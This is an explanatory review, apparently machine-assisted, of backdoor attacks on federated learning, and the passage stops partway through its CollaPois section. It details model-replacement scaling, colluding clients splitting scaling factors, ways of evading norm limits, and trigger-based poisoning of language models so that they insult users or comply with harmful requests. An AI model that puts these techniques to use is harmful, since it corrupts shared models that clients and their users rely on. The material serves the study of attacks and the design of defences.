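# Colluding clients and backdoors in federated learning: how the number of attackers changes the strength of the attack

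## What is a federated backdoor, and how are its attackers counted?

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data that stays with its owners, called clients, such as phones, hospitals or banks. Each client trains a copy of the model on its own data and sends a central server only its update, which is the resulting change to the model's parameters. The server combines the updates into one shared model. The name comes from McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016), in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*. They had phones in mind, where photos and typed messages could help train image classifiers and keyboard predictors, but much of that data is private. By 2019 Google was using the method in its Gboard keyboard and Apple in its QuickType keyboard, according to Kairouz, McMahan and colleagues (2019), in *Advances and Open Problems in Federated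 Learning*.

The server never sees the clients' data, so it cannot check what a client trained on. An attacker who controls a client can exploit this to plant a backdoor in the shared model, meaning a hidden behaviour that only certain inputs trigger. An attacker with several clients can presumably do more than an attacker with one, but saying how much more requires care because "the number of attackers" has at least four meanings in this literature.

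### One round of federated averaging

Training proceeds in rounds. At the start of each round, the server picks n of the N clients, usually at random; the ratio n/N is the selection fraction. The server sends these clients the current model, and each client trains it on local data and returns an update. The server may drop clients that take too long. It then combines the updates it has, uses the result to change the shared model, and starts the next round. Kairouz and colleagues give 500 to 10,000 rounds as the typical range for models trained on mobile devices.

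The standard rule for combining updates is federated averaging, or FedAvg. Write $w_t$ for the parameters of the shared model in round t, $S_t$ for the set of selected clients, $\Delta_k$ for the update from client k, and $d_k$ for the number of training examples that client k holds. Then

$$w_{t+1} = w_t + \eta \, \frac{\sum_{k \in S_t} d_k \Delta_k}{\sum_{k \in S_t} d_k}$$

The factor η is the server learning rate. At η = 1 the server adds the full weighted mean of the updates to the model. *Can You Really Backdoor Federated Learning?* (Sun, Kairouz and colleagues, 2019) averages updates in this way. McMahan and colleagues average the clients' whole models instead, which is equivalent at η = 1. If all selected clients hold equally many examples, each update has weight 1/n. With ten such clients and η = 1, if one update moves a parameter by 0.5 and the other nine leave it unchanged, the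 shared parameter moves by 0.05.

Averaging neural networks does not always produce a good model. McMahan and colleagues trained two digit classifiers on separate sets of 600 images. The average was a bad model when the two started from different random parameters, but it had a lower loss than either classifier when they started from the same parameters. In federated averaging, every client in a round also starts from the same shared model.

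Papers differ in two ways that make them hard to compare. First, many backdoor studies give every update the weight 1/n regardless of how much data the client holds. Dao, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) explain in *BackFed*, a benchmark of attacks and defences, that this stops a malicious client from gaining influence by overstating the size of its dataset. Second, Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues (2018), in *How To Backdoor Federated Learning*, divide the sum of the updates by N rather than n, so the server takes the full average only at η = N/n. With 100 clients and ten selected, η = 1 in their notation moves the model a tenth as far as η = 1 in the formula above.

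### Triggers in images and in text

A backdoor's trigger is the input pattern that activates it. In an example from Kairouz and colleagues, the attacker adds a small visual mark to training pictures of green cars and labels them as birds. The trained model associates the mark with birds, so the attacker can later put the same mark on any picture of a green car to get the wrong answer. *SoK* (Lian, Zeng and Wang, 2026), a review of multi-client backdoors that includes its own experiments, uses a trigger of four bars in the top-left corner of a photo. Each bar is one pixel high and six wide, so the trigger covers 24 of the photo's 1,024 pixels.

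In a language model, the trigger can be a word. *FedGraph* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) inserts the nonsense word "BadMagic" at a random place in the prompt. When asked to name five popular musical instruments, the model lists five, but it answers with an insult if the request contains "BadMagic". Ordinary words also work. One of the triggers in *Revisiting Backdoor Threat in Federated Instruction Tuning from a Signal Aggregation Perspective* (Zhao, Hu and Liu, 2026) is "Firstly", which an innocent user might well type.

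Bagdasaryan and colleagues describe semantic backdoors, which need no change to the input, so the attacker has to act only during training. In their examples, an image classifier labels every car with a racing stripe as a bird, and a keyboard model suggests the attacker's chosen word to finish a certain sentence. Sun and colleagues give the example of a model that suggests a particular restaurant after the words "my favorite restaurant is".

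### What counts as success

The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of triggered test inputs for which the model gives the attacker's chosen output. For classifiers, researchers normally leave out inputs whose correct label is already the attacker's target, since those would count as successes even for an unattacked model.

A high ASR alone can mislead, particularly for language models. The difference between the ASR with and without the trigger is a better measure of the backdoor. Chen and colleagues measured both on LLaMA-2, a 7-billion-parameter open model. An attack meant to produce insulting answers had an ASR of 71% with the trigger "BadMagic" in the prompt and 0% without it. An attack meant to make the model comply with harmful requests had an ASR of 48% with the trigger and 44% without it, so the poisoned training mostly made the model more compliant in general.

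Clean accuracy is the model's accuracy on inputs without the trigger. An attacker wants to preserve it because a drop would draw attention, and because ASR means little if the model no longer works.

Persistence is the ASR a stated number of rounds after the last malicious update, with only honest clients training in between. Lian and colleagues insist on this period of honest training because a high ASR while the attacker is still sending updates shows exposure, not whether the backdoor will last. Of the nineteen studies of multi-client backdoors that they review, twelve report no such period. Dao and colleagues use a related measure, lifespan, which is the number of rounds after the attack stops for which the ASR stays above 50%. Their results show why ASR during the attack and lifespan need to be measured separately. Against plain FedAvg, with 10% of clients compromised, a fixed image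 trigger reached an average ASR of about 58% on a photo dataset and 65% on a handwriting dataset over the last thirty rounds of the attack, but the backdoor's lifespan was 263 rounds on the first and 48 on the second.

### Poisoning the data, poisoning the update

A compromised client is one whose training or updates the attacker controls. In Bagdasaryan and colleagues' threat model, the attacker controls the client's local data, its training procedure, and the parameters it submits, and can change all of these from round to round. The attacker does not control the server's averaging rule or the honest clients.

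In data poisoning, the attacker changes only the client's training data. The attacker adds examples that carry the trigger and the attacker's label, and the client then trains by the prescribed procedure. The share of poisoned data varies considerably between studies. Chen and colleagues poison half of each malicious client's data, while Dao and colleagues poison 20 examples in every batch of 64. In model poisoning, the attacker alters the update itself, for instance by scaling it up so that it survives the averaging. Kairouz and colleagues point out that data poisoning is formally a special case of model poisoning, since poisoned data also changes the update.

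Model poisoning can require far fewer attackers than data poisoning. In a word-prediction task with 80,000 clients, Bagdasaryan and colleagues needed 8 compromised clients to reach 50% accuracy on the backdoor task with model poisoning, against 400 with data poisoning. This fiftyfold difference comes from one task and one pair of attacks, so it may not hold in general. Kairouz and colleagues conjectured that model poisoning is provably stronger than data poisoning but knew of no formal proof.

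Data poisoning does not require a compromised client. In the experiments of Zhao and colleagues, all ten clients are honest, but somebody has planted triggered examples in the public data they train on. With 10% of the training examples poisoned and spread over the clients, the ASR was between 93% and 99.5% on two question-answering datasets and two language models. When only some clients held poisoned data, the ASR rose from under 1% with one affected client in ten to over 60% with four. Since no client in the study is compromised, the useful count is the number of clients with poisoned data.

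### Fleets of devices and groups of institutions

Kairouz and colleagues divide federated learning into two settings. Cross-device learning involves up to ten billion phones or other devices, from which the server selects perhaps 50 to 5,000 per round. Only a fraction of the devices are available at any time, and each will probably help train a given model at most once. Cross-silo learning involves 2 to 100 organisations, such as hospitals or banks, which are nearly always available and mostly take part in every round. These categories are loose. *Research in Collaborative Learning Does Not Serve Cross-Silo Federated Learning in Practice* (2025), an interview study of practitioners, uses them but notes that researchers have paid less attention to the cross-silo setting. For federated training of language models, Chen and colleagues expect a few dozen to a few hundred institutions.

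A single compromised client may have little influence in a large fleet of devices but a great deal among ten institutions. Most simulations fall between these sizes. A common setup has 100 clients and selects ten per round, or 10%. Sun and colleagues suggest that a realistic mobile deployment would have ten million phones and select 100 to 1,000 per round, which is at most 0.01%.

In both settings the clients' data are usually non-IID (not independent and identically distributed), meaning that the distribution differs from one client to another, as when one person photographs dogs and another photographs food. Researchers often simulate this by dividing a standard dataset in random proportions drawn from a Dirichlet distribution with parameter alpha. A small alpha gives most examples of a class to a few clients, and a large alpha gives every client a similar mixture. Dao and colleagues found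 alphas of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9 in different backdoor papers. The same alpha can also describe different conditions, since Chen and colleagues divide their texts by length, while image studies usually divide by label. Other datasets come already divided, such as handwriting sorted by writer. Non-IID data matter for backdoors because honest clients' updates then differ more from one another, so a malicious update stands out less.

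### Four counts of attackers

With M for the number of compromised clients, a statement about "more attackers" can refer to any of these:

- M itself, the clients that the attacker controls.
- M/N, their share of all clients.
- m, the number of malicious updates that reach the server in a given round.
- U, the number of malicious updates over the whole run.

The first two describe what the attacker controls, and the other two describe what enters the average and when. If the server selects clients uniformly at random, m averages nM/N, but it varies from round to round and is often zero when M is small.

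Sun and colleagues used data from 3,383 writers and selected 30 writers per round. If 3.3% of the writers are malicious, about 112, there is one malicious update per round on average. If 0.33% are malicious, about 11, there is one every ten rounds. The attack behaved similarly under random selection and under a fixed schedule with a single attacker at exactly those intervals, though it was slightly more effective under the fixed schedule.

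Under other schedules, the compromised share of the federation, M/N, does not determine the share of malicious updates in each round. Dao and colleagues distinguish single-shot attacks (the attacker takes part in one round with a scaled-up update), fixed-frequency attacks, and multi-shot attacks (the attackers keep poisoning throughout a window of rounds). Some multi-shot studies force every compromised client into every round of the window. If four attackers are always among the ten selected clients, they supply 40% of each average whether the federation has a hundred members or a million. Papers often omit these details. Lian and colleagues examined fifteen papers that use the best-known split-trigger attack, in which each attacker trains on one piece of the trigger, as a standard test. Four do not report how many clients run the attack, and eight do not report whether those clients were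 forced into rounds or sampled.

The same counts explain the large difference between fleets of phones and federations of institutions. One compromised bank in a ten-member federation that selects every member each round contributes twenty malicious updates in twenty rounds. An attacker would need about 200 phones to contribute twenty updates in a fleet of ten million, with a thousand phones selected in each of a thousand rounds. Each of those updates would also have a weight of 1/1,000 instead of 1/10.

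Colluding clients are compromised clients that work towards one backdoor under a common plan. Kairouz and colleagues distinguish collusion within a round from collusion across rounds, where earlier participants coordinate with later ones. Only collusion within a round requires m to be at least 2 in some round.

### The attacker budget

To make attacks comparable, Lian and colleagues define an attacker budget with five entries: the number of controlled clients (M), the number of malicious updates (U), the number of poisoned samples behind those updates (P), the cumulative weight of those updates in the server's averages (Ω), and the total number of trigger pixels in the poisoned samples (Q). The budget includes Q because a client that trains on only a piece of the trigger puts fewer pixels on each image. Q suits image triggers, but text triggers would need a different count, perhaps of tokens.

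A hypothetical federation shows what the budget adds. It has 100 clients with 500 images each, and in each of 50 rounds the server selects ten clients and weights them equally. An attacker controls four clients, each of which puts a 24-pixel trigger on 100 of its images and trains as usual. In one version of the attack, the server samples these four like any other clients. In the other, the experimenter includes them in every round. The table gives expected values for the sampled version and counts a poisoned image once for every update it is used in.

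| | Sampled at random | Present in every round |
|---|---|---|
| Controlled clients, M | 4 | 4 |
| Share of clients, M/N | 4% | 4% |
| Malicious updates per round, m | 0.4 on average | 4 |
| Malicious updates in the run, U | 20 | 200 |
| Poisoned samples, P | 2,000 | 20,000 |
| Aggregation weight, Ω (of 50) | 2 | 20 |
| Trigger pixels, Q | 48,000 | 480,000 |

A paper could accurately describe both as attacks by 4% of the clients, even though one has ten times the budget of the other in every entry except M.

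The entries can also change separately. Suppose the server weights updates by dataset size and accepts whatever size a client reports. In a round with nine honest clients that have 500 images each, a compromised client that reports 2,000 images instead of 500 raises its weight from 0.10 to about 0.31. This increases Ω but leaves M, U, P and Q unchanged.

Lian and colleagues' budget still leaves out how long the malicious clients train locally and how much they scale up their updates, both of which affect the outcome. Lian and colleagues recommend reporting the length of local training separately. Two attacks with identical budgets can differ a great deal if one of them multiplies every update by ten, yet only one of the fifteen papers they examined states whether the attackers' updates were scaled.

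## What can one compromised client do alone?

The simplest attack with one client is to poison its data, train as usual and return the result. This achieves very little against federated averaging, because the server gives the update a weight of 1/n and the other n − 1 updates do not support the backdoor. In the earlier example with ten clients, an update that moved a parameter by 0.5 moved the shared parameter by only 0.05.

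A compromised client can strengthen its backdoor by repeating the attack, but progress is slow. Suppose it trains towards the same backdoored value every time it participates, and the honest clients leave that parameter unchanged. With ten equally weighted clients per round and a server rate of 1, each appearance closes a tenth of the remaining gap to that value, so five appearances close 41% of it and 22 close 90%. In a federation of 100 clients, the server selects the compromised client in about one round out of ten, so 22 appearances take roughly 220 rounds. This estimate is optimistic for the attacker, because honest clients also change the parameter.

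### Model replacement

An attacker who controls the update as well as the data can undo the dilution by sending a larger update. Let X be the backdoored model that the attacker wants the server to end up with, and let $p_k$ be the aggregation weight of client k, so that the weights in a round add up to 1. Federated averaging with the attacker as client a gives

$$w_{t+1} = w_t + \eta\, p_a \Delta_a + \eta \sum_{k \neq a} p_k \Delta_k$$

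Setting $w_{t+1} = X$ and solving for the attacker's update gives

$$\Delta_a = \frac{1}{\eta\, p_a}(X - w_t) - \frac{1}{p_a}\sum_{k \neq a} p_k \Delta_k$$

The attacker cannot see the honest updates in the second term. Bagdasaryan and colleagues argue that it can ignore them once the shared model is close to convergence, because the honest updates then point in different directions and largely cancel. That leaves

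$$\Delta_a \approx \beta\,(X - w_t), \qquad \beta = \frac{1}{\eta\, p_a}$$

With n equally weighted clients, β = n/η, which is 10 for ten clients at a server rate of 1. In the example, the attacker sends a change of 5 instead of 0.5, and the shared parameter moves by the full 0.5. The honest updates still add their usual contribution, so the result is the attacker's model X plus roughly one round of ordinary training. The attacker therefore wants an X that also does the main task well, and gets one by mixing clean and backdoored examples in every training batch.

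The scaling factor, n/η, depends on the number of clients per round as well as the server's rate, which can make published values confusing. Bagdasaryan and colleagues used a factor of 100 in both of their tasks. In the notation used here, their image task had ten clients per round and a server rate of 0.1, while their word-prediction task had a hundred clients per round and a rate of about 1.

### The single-shot experiments of 2018

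Bagdasaryan and colleagues tested whether one scaled update in one round is enough. Their image task used CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photos in ten classes, split among 100 clients with a Dirichlet alpha of 0.9. The server selected ten clients per round. The backdoor made the model label a car as a bird if the car was green, had racing stripes, or was in front of a striped wall. The dataset contains 30, 21 and 12 such photos respectively, and the experimenters gave the attacker all but three, which they kept for testing. The attacker also had 640 ordinary images, the same as everyone else, and trained for six passes over its data, while honest clients made two.

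The word-prediction task had 83,293 clients, each a Reddit user, and 100 were selected per round. The attacker wanted the model to finish a chosen phrase with a chosen word, for instance "pasta from Astoria is" with "delicious".

In each run, the attacker took part in one round, with five rounds of honest training before it and 95 after. Accuracy on the backdoor task immediately rose to almost 100% and then declined gradually, while accuracy on the main task did not change. Data poisoning without scaling did not introduce the backdoor. Scaling factors below 100 also gave high backdoor accuracy in the word-prediction task, so the attacker does not need the exact value. One update could introduce ten word-prediction backdoors at once, each with at least 90% accuracy, while main-task accuracy fell by less than 1%.

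In another experiment, the server selected attackers at random over 100 rounds. On CIFAR-10, an attacker controlling one client (1% of the total) matched the average backdoor accuracy of a data-poisoning attacker controlling 20% of the clients.

These results are strong, but the setting favoured the attacker. The image test measured success on 1,000 rotated and cropped versions of only three held-out photos, so it was a narrow test of whether the backdoor generalises. When the experimenters switched to a pixel pattern meant to work on any picture, the attacker needed 20,000 ordinary images to keep the model from calling nearly everything a bird, whereas an ordinary client in the main experiment trained on 640. Most importantly, the server accepted updates of any length. Wen, Geiping and colleagues (2022), in *Thinking Two Moves Ahead*, note that industrial systems have since widely adopted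 a limit on update length, mainly in response to this attack.

### Why the backdoor fades

After the attacker's round, honest clients keep training on data that doesn't reward the backdoor. Zhang, Panda and colleagues illustrate the problem in *Neurotoxin* (2022) with a backdoor that sits in a single parameter. If the main task also uses that parameter, honest updates may push it back in any later round, so the chance that the backdoor has survived falls with every round. Dai and Li describe the same process in *Chameleon* (2023) as catastrophic forgetting, the tendency of neural networks to lose an old task while they learn a new one. They add that honest clients with many genuine images of the target class slow the forgetting, because they keep reinforcing features that the poisoned images share.

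How quickly a backdoor fades depends on what it is and when it is inserted. In the experiments of Bagdasaryan and colleagues, the striped-wall backdoor lasted longer than the green-car one, probably because green cars resemble pictures that honest clients hold. Word-prediction backdoors faded faster if the trigger phrase was common or the target word rare, though even a poor one stayed effective for more than 20 rounds. Backdoors inserted in the first rounds of a 10,000-round run disappeared quickly, while those inserted after round 1,000 tended to last. This fits the derivation above, since honest updates point in similar directions early in training and their large sum overwrites the attacker's change, whereas later they mostly cancel out.

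The training settings of the server and the honest clients also affect the attack. Dao and colleagues found that a higher server learning rate makes a backdoor take hold faster but also vanish faster once the attack stops. Lachnit and Karame (2025), in *On Hyperparameters and Backdoor-Resistance in Horizontal Federated Learning*, studied A3FL, a 2023 attack that keeps adapting its trigger to the shared model. In the original A3FL experiments, the honest clients' learning rate dropped sharply just as the attack began. With a constant rate, the backdoor's lifespan fell by up to 79%, but clean accuracy also fell by up to 9.7%. With better-tuned settings for the honest clients, the lifespan fell by up to 98.6% for a loss of 2.9 points in clean accuracy, without any defence. Some reported persistence therefore comes from how the honest clients were trained, so a persistence figure is hard to interpret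 without those settings.

A lone client could in principle renew a fading backdoor, but only when the server selects it again. In a federation of 100 clients with ten selected per round, that happens about every ten rounds. In a fleet of ten million phones with a thousand selected per round, it happens about every 10,000 rounds, as long as the longest typical training run.

### Planning for other clients' updates

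Most early attacks optimise the backdoor for the current round only. In the attack by Wen and colleagues, the attacker simulates several further rounds of federated averaging, using samples of its own clean data to stand in for the other clients. It then chooses the update that keeps the backdoor working throughout the simulated rounds. The server in these experiments limits the length of every update, so the attacker cannot use model replacement.

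The main test on CIFAR-10 had 100 clients, with ten updates per round. One attacker took part in 100 randomly chosen rounds out of the first 500, and training continued to round 2,000. After the attack window, the planning attack kept a backdoor accuracy of around 65%, against 25% for the attack of Bagdasaryan and colleagues scaled up to the bound. The averages over five runs and all rounds after the last malicious update were 74% and 48%. The advantage was large on Reddit (31% against 11%) but small on a sentiment-analysis task (30% against 27%). The attacker's simulation worked well with only 100 images, but not with random noise in place of images.

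One attacker per round does not mean one compromised client, however. With 100 clients and ten selected per round, a single client would appear about 50 times in 500 rounds, so the 100 malicious updates in the CIFAR-10 schedule correspond to about two compromised clients. The Reddit task had 2,000 clients and 50 malicious updates, and the sentiment task had 1,000 clients and 100 malicious updates. At ten clients per round, either would take about 20 compromised clients. The experiments show what a given number of isolated malicious updates can do, but a lone client would usually not be selected often enough to send that many. Wen and colleagues also found that the attack needed more rounds once each average included more than 20 clients.

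### Triggers fitted to the model

Another approach changes the trigger instead of the update. In *IBA* (2023), Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues trained a small network to generate a faint pattern for each image that already tends to make the model misclassify it. The compromised client then trains on these altered images, so the shared model has less to learn than it would with an arbitrary patch.

The attack used one compromised client that took part in every tenth round. Under FedAvg the ASR was 87% on CIFAR-10, 99% on the handwritten digits of MNIST and 94% on Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes of small photos. On CIFAR-10, 250 rounds after the client left, the ASR was still 83%, while that of a split-trigger attack by four clients, each appearing equally often and none scaling its updates, fell from 70% to 43%. The two attacks used entirely different triggers, so the comparison is weak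 evidence about the value of extra clients. Taking part in every tenth round matches the average for a 10% selection fraction, but without the long gaps that random selection would produce.

*DOPA* (Qin, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tests the harder case, in which the server selects ten of 100 clients at random each round and only one of the 100 is malicious. The attack lasts 50 rounds, so the malicious client is selected about five times. The paper compares three attacks. Neurotoxin confines the malicious change to parameters that honest training rarely alters, A3FL adapts its trigger to the shared model, and DOPA, the paper's own attack, optimises the trigger against several simulated versions of honest training. The table gives the ASR in percent under FedAvg, averaged over the ten rounds after the attack.

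| One compromised client | CIFAR-10, alpha 0.9 | CIFAR-10, alpha 0.1 | Tiny ImageNet, alpha 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neurotoxin | 0.8 | 1.1 | 0.3 |
| A3FL | 99.2 | 17.0 | 58.2 |
| DOPA | 100 | 100 | 78.0 |

Neurotoxin needed more clients, reaching 63.5% in the first setting with ten. In the other two attacks, the trigger appears to make up for having fewer clients, although A3FL lost most of its success when the clients' data differed strongly. All the runs used a single random seed, which is a weakness because the number of appearances in 50 rounds varies by about two in either direction.

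A high ASR for an optimised trigger does not show that the client planted a backdoor, though. Qin and colleagues applied a DOPA trigger to a CIFAR-10 model that had never received a malicious update, and it succeeded on 50% of images. Dao and colleagues found that optimised triggers such as IBA's reached an ASR of up to 60% on CIFAR-10 before any poisoning began. Both groups conclude that such triggers work partly as adversarial perturbations, patterns that fool even a model with no backdoor. Bagdasaryan and colleagues had already remarked that an attacker who can alter the input when the model is in use may not need a backdoor.

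The relevant baseline for the single-client results is therefore the optimised trigger's success rate on an unpoisoned model. Nguyen and colleagues instead give 9.5% as the success rate without an attack on CIFAR-10, which is about chance with ten classes. Against the first baseline, perhaps half of the reported success comes from the poisoning. This may also explain part of the persistence, since honest training has less to overwrite if much of the effect never came from the malicious update. The trigger's effect without poisoning seems to depend on the task, since Qin and colleagues' trigger had little success on Tiny ImageNet when the server filtered out the malicious updates.

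Dao and colleagues also tested these attacks under random selection with 10% of the clients compromised, which gives about one malicious update per round on CIFAR-10. In that setting, IBA reached 100% and A3FL 97%, compared with 58% for a fixed trigger. Their benchmark has no corresponding result for a single compromised client.

### What still limits one client

A client that scales its update by 10 or 100 sends an update with a far larger norm than those of other clients. If the server can see individual updates, it can reject this one or scale it down. In Dao and colleagues' benchmark, a scaled attack in a single round, with all the compromised clients taking part, had an ASR of 99.4% on CIFAR-10 under FedAvg and 0% with norm clipping. Some systems use secure aggregation, a cryptographic protocol that reveals only the sum of the updates, so the server cannot identify the oversized one.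 Researchers have also proposed ways to make malicious updates look more ordinary, but these usually weaken the attack.

If the server limits every update to length C and weights n clients equally, one client can move the shared model by at most ηC/n in each round it joins. To move the model a distance D, it must join at least nD/(ηC) rounds, even if honest clients' updates never counteract its own. For D = 2, C = 1 and η = 1, that is 20 rounds with ten clients per round and 200 with a hundred.

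Extra clients most directly relieve the limit on how often an attacker can send updates. Lian and colleagues compared one attacker with four on CIFAR-10, using scaled updates and a complete trigger for both. A hundred honest rounds after the attack, four clients that each sent one update had an attack success rate (ASR) 22.8 points higher than one client that sent one. A lone client that sent four updates came within 6.1 points of the group. Lian and colleagues fixed the rounds in which the attackers took part. If the server instead picked ten of 100 clients at random each round, a lone client would need about 40 rounds to be picked four times, while four clients would reach four picks between them in about ten.

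## How do several attackers' updates add up, and when do they cancel?

Averaging dilutes a lone malicious client's update, and the server rarely selects that client. Compromising more clients helps with both problems. Updates from clients selected in the same round add up in the average, and clients selected in different rounds can each restore a backdoor that has begun to fade. Both effects depend on the clients pushing the model the same way. Attackers with different goals can destroy each other's backdoors, though studies disagree on how often this happens.

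### Sharing the scaling factor

In model replacement, a lone client multiplies its change by n/η to offset the averaging. Several clients in one round can share that factor. Sun and colleagues assume that attackers who appear together coordinate and divide the scaled update evenly. With equal weights, each of the m compromised clients then sends

$$\Delta_a = \frac{n}{\eta\, m}\,(X - w_t)$$

and the average still lands near the backdoored model X. With ten clients per round and η = 1, one attacker needs a factor of 10, two need 5 each, and four need 2.5 each. The shared model ends up in the same place every time, and only the length of the individual updates changes. That matters if the server limits each update to length C, because m aligned clients can then move the model by up to ηmC/n per round. In the earlier example, a single client needed 20 rounds to move the model far enough. Four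 clients that joined every round would need five.

To divide the scaling factor correctly, each attacker has to know m, the number of attackers selected in that round, which varies when the server selects clients at random. If the server selects two attackers and each, unaware of the other, uses the full factor, together they move the model by 2(X − w_t), and it ends up as far past X as it was short of it before. If each attacker always divides by four but the server selects only one, the model moves a quarter of the way to X. Lian and colleagues distinguish attackers who agree on a plan before training from attackers who exchange information every round. They note that the exchange needs a side channel and synchronised participation, both of which take effort to arrange in a deployed network. Attackers need this kind of exchange to divide the scaling factor exactly.

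### A toy model of aligned and scattered updates

Clients that do not scale their updates can still gain from numbers, because aligned updates add in full while scattered ones partly cancel. A toy model, which leaves out most of what happens in real training, gives a sense of the size of this effect. Suppose that every update has length 1, that the m malicious updates all point in the same direction, and that the n − m honest updates are mutually orthogonal, meaning at right angles to one another. The malicious updates then sum to a vector of length m. By Pythagoras, the honest ones sum to a vector of length √(n − m). The two lengths are equal when

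$$m = \sqrt{n-m}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad m = \frac{\sqrt{4n+1}-1}{2}$$

This gives about 2.7 attackers for n = 10 and 9.5 for n = 100. A larger round takes more attackers to balance, but they make up a smaller share of its clients, 9.5% instead of 27%.

Attackers whose updates don't share a direction lose most of this advantage. If their updates are orthogonal to one another, like those of the honest clients, the sum has a length of only √m. In a round of ten, four aligned attackers produce a sum of length 4, against about 2.4 for the six honest clients, while four attackers with orthogonal updates produce a sum of length 2.

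Real honest updates are not fully scattered. They share a direction, since otherwise averaging them would not improve the model. Charles, Garrett and colleagues (2021), in *On Large-Cohort Training for Federated Learning*, measured the cosine similarity of honest updates, which is 1 for vectors in the same direction and 0 for orthogonal ones. Under federated averaging the updates were nearly orthogonal across their tasks. They were clearly less so under FedSGD, a variant in which each client computes a single gradient step on all its data. Even a small similarity matters in a large round, however. If k unit-length updates have an average pairwise cosine of ρ, their sum has length

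$$\sqrt{k + k(k-1)\rho}$$

and the second term grows with the square of k. The table shows how many aligned attackers balance the honest clients when ρ is 0 and when it is 0.05, a value chosen only for illustration.

| Clients per round, n | Attackers at balance, ρ = 0 | Attackers at balance, ρ = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.7 (27%) | 3.0 (30%) |
| 100 | 9.5 (9.5%) | 20 (20%) |
| 1,000 | 31 (3.1%) | 184 (18%) |

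With ten clients per round, the shared direction hardly changes the number of attackers needed. With a thousand, it raises that number about sixfold, and the share of attackers needed levels off instead of falling towards zero.

Honest updates cancel an attack only to the extent that they point against it. With one attacker among 100 clients, the sum of the honest updates is about ten times as long as the attacker's update, but if that sum is orthogonal to the attacker's direction, averaging still moves the model by the full 1/100 of the attacker's update. Balance, the point at which attackers supply half of the pull in a round, measured by length, is therefore not a threshold for a successful backdoor.

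### Renewing a backdoor over several rounds

Compromised clients selected in different rounds cannot add their updates directly, but they can leave honest training less time to erase the backdoor between attacks. If the server selects ten of 100 clients per round, a single compromised client appears about every ten rounds. With five compromised clients, one appears about every two rounds, and with ten, about one appears per round.

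The earlier estimate for a lone client can be extended to show how much extra clients could help. Each appearance still closes a tenth of the remaining gap, but the estimate now assumes that each round of honest training undoes 1% of the progress. If the appearances are evenly spaced, the progress just after each one settles at 54% with one compromised client, 85% with five and 92% with ten. The first few extra clients therefore help much more than later ones. If honest training undid the progress faster, all three figures would be lower and extra clients would have more room to help.

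Attackers' updates can add up without any contact between the attackers, as long as they all teach the same trigger and the same label. Timing still matters, though. Lian and colleagues cite an attack that splits its trigger over time slices of the input, and its backdoor could disappear when the server selected the attackers only early in training. In Sun and colleagues' handwriting experiments, where honest clients also held correctly labelled examples of the targeted digits, the attack weakened once the malicious share fell below 1%, or roughly one malicious update every three rounds.

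### A shared target model: CollaPois

Attackers that only poison their data do not necessarily send aligned updates. *A Client-level Assessment of Collaborative Backdoor Poisoning in Non-IID Federated Learning* (Lai, Khalil and colleagues, 2025) measured the angles between such updates on FEMNIST, a handwriting dataset already divided by writer. The poisoned updates were about as scattered as the honest ones, because each client's own data still shaped its update. The poisoned updates presumably share some component that teaches the trigger, so real data poisoning falls between the two extremes of the toy model.

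Lai and colleagues' attack, CollaPois, removes the scatter. The attacker pools the data of all its clients, adds triggered examples with the wrong label, and trains one backdoored model X on the mixture, outside the federation. Every compromised client receives X. Whenever the server selects one of them, it skips local training and sends

$$\Delta_a = \psi\,(X - w_t)$$

where ψ is a random number between a and b, and b is at most 1. In the main experiments ψ lies between 0.9 and 1. All malicious updates in a round therefore point in exactly the same direction, and the clients need no contact once they have X. Since ψ never exceeds 1, they do not scale their updates up. If m of n selected clients are compromised and η = 1, the model covers roughly m/n of the remaining distance to X in that round, apart from the honest contribution.

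#### How many clients does the theorem require?

Lai and colleagues' first theorem gives a minimum number of compromised clients. It counts a round as successful if the shared model moves closer to X. The proof gives all updates the same maximum length and considers a worst case in which every honest update points partly against the malicious direction. An honest update at an angle β to that direction then opposes it by cos β, while each malicious update contributes ψ. The attack succeeds if

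$$\sum_{\text{malicious}} \psi_c \;\ge\; \sum_{\text{honest}} \cos\beta_i$$

The proof replaces cos β with its approximation 1 − β²/2 and averages over the clients. If the angles have mean μ and standard deviation σ, in radians, the result is

$$M \;\ge\; \frac{2-\sigma^2-\mu^2}{a+b+2-\sigma^2-\mu^2}\,N$$

Attackers need fewer clients when the mean angle is larger. Lai and colleagues conclude that greater differences among honest clients' data therefore help the attackers, because such data produce more scattered updates.

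The approximation is accurate for small angles but poor for the large ones that matter here. The table shows the results of the formula and of solving the same condition with the exact cosine, both with a = 0.9, b = 1 and no spread (σ = 0).

| Mean angle | Share of clients required by the formula | Share required with the exact cosine |
|---|---|---|
| 60° | 32% | 34% |
| 75° | 13% | 21% |
| 80° | 2.6% | 15% |
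| 85° | none | 8.4% |
| 90° | none | none |

The formula's required share of attackers falls to zero at a mean angle of about 81°, but with the exact cosine it falls to zero only at 90°. With the exact cosine, 1% of clients would be enough only at mean angles above roughly 89.4°.

Angles that close to 90° are quite plausible, because two unrelated directions in a network with millions of parameters are almost always nearly orthogonal. But an orthogonal honest update has no component against the attack, so a single malicious client meets the theorem's condition. The theorem then shows only that the model moves at least slightly towards X, not how far it moves or whether the backdoor works. The worst case is also hard to reconcile with near-orthogonality, since unrelated honest updates would point slightly towards X about as often as away from it.

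The theorem also counts all N clients, although the server averages only the selected ones. In Lai and colleagues' sentiment task, each of 5,600 clients takes part in a round with probability 1%. If 1% of them are compromised, about 57% of rounds include no malicious update, so those rounds cannot meet the theorem's condition. Lai and colleagues acknowledge that the shares of compromised clients they tested, 0.1% to 1%, are below the theorem's minimum. The attack often worked anyway, so an attack can succeed over a whole run without reaching that minimum.

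Lai and colleagues' second theorem states that the shared model ends up in a small region around X. The proof assumes that, after a compromised client's round, the shared model equals that client's submitted model plus a small error. But when the server averages n clients' models, one such update moves the shared model only about 1/n of the way to the submitted model, so the error includes most of the original distance. Their simplified loss function leads to a different result. It sums the squared distance from the shared model to each honest client's preferred model and, once for each compromised client, to X. Its minimum is the average of all these models, so if 1% of clients are compromised, it lies only 1% of the way from the honest average to X. The shared model can settle near X only if honest clients do not pull it back. That may happen in practice because X also performs the main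 task well, but the theorem does not prove it.

#### What happened at 0.1% to 1%

The experiments are stronger evidence. They used the sentiment task, which classifies tweets, and FEMNIST with 3,400 clients. Training used either federated averaging or one of two methods that adapt the model to each client. The baselines were data poisoning, model replacement and the split-trigger attack DBA, all with the same number of compromised clients.

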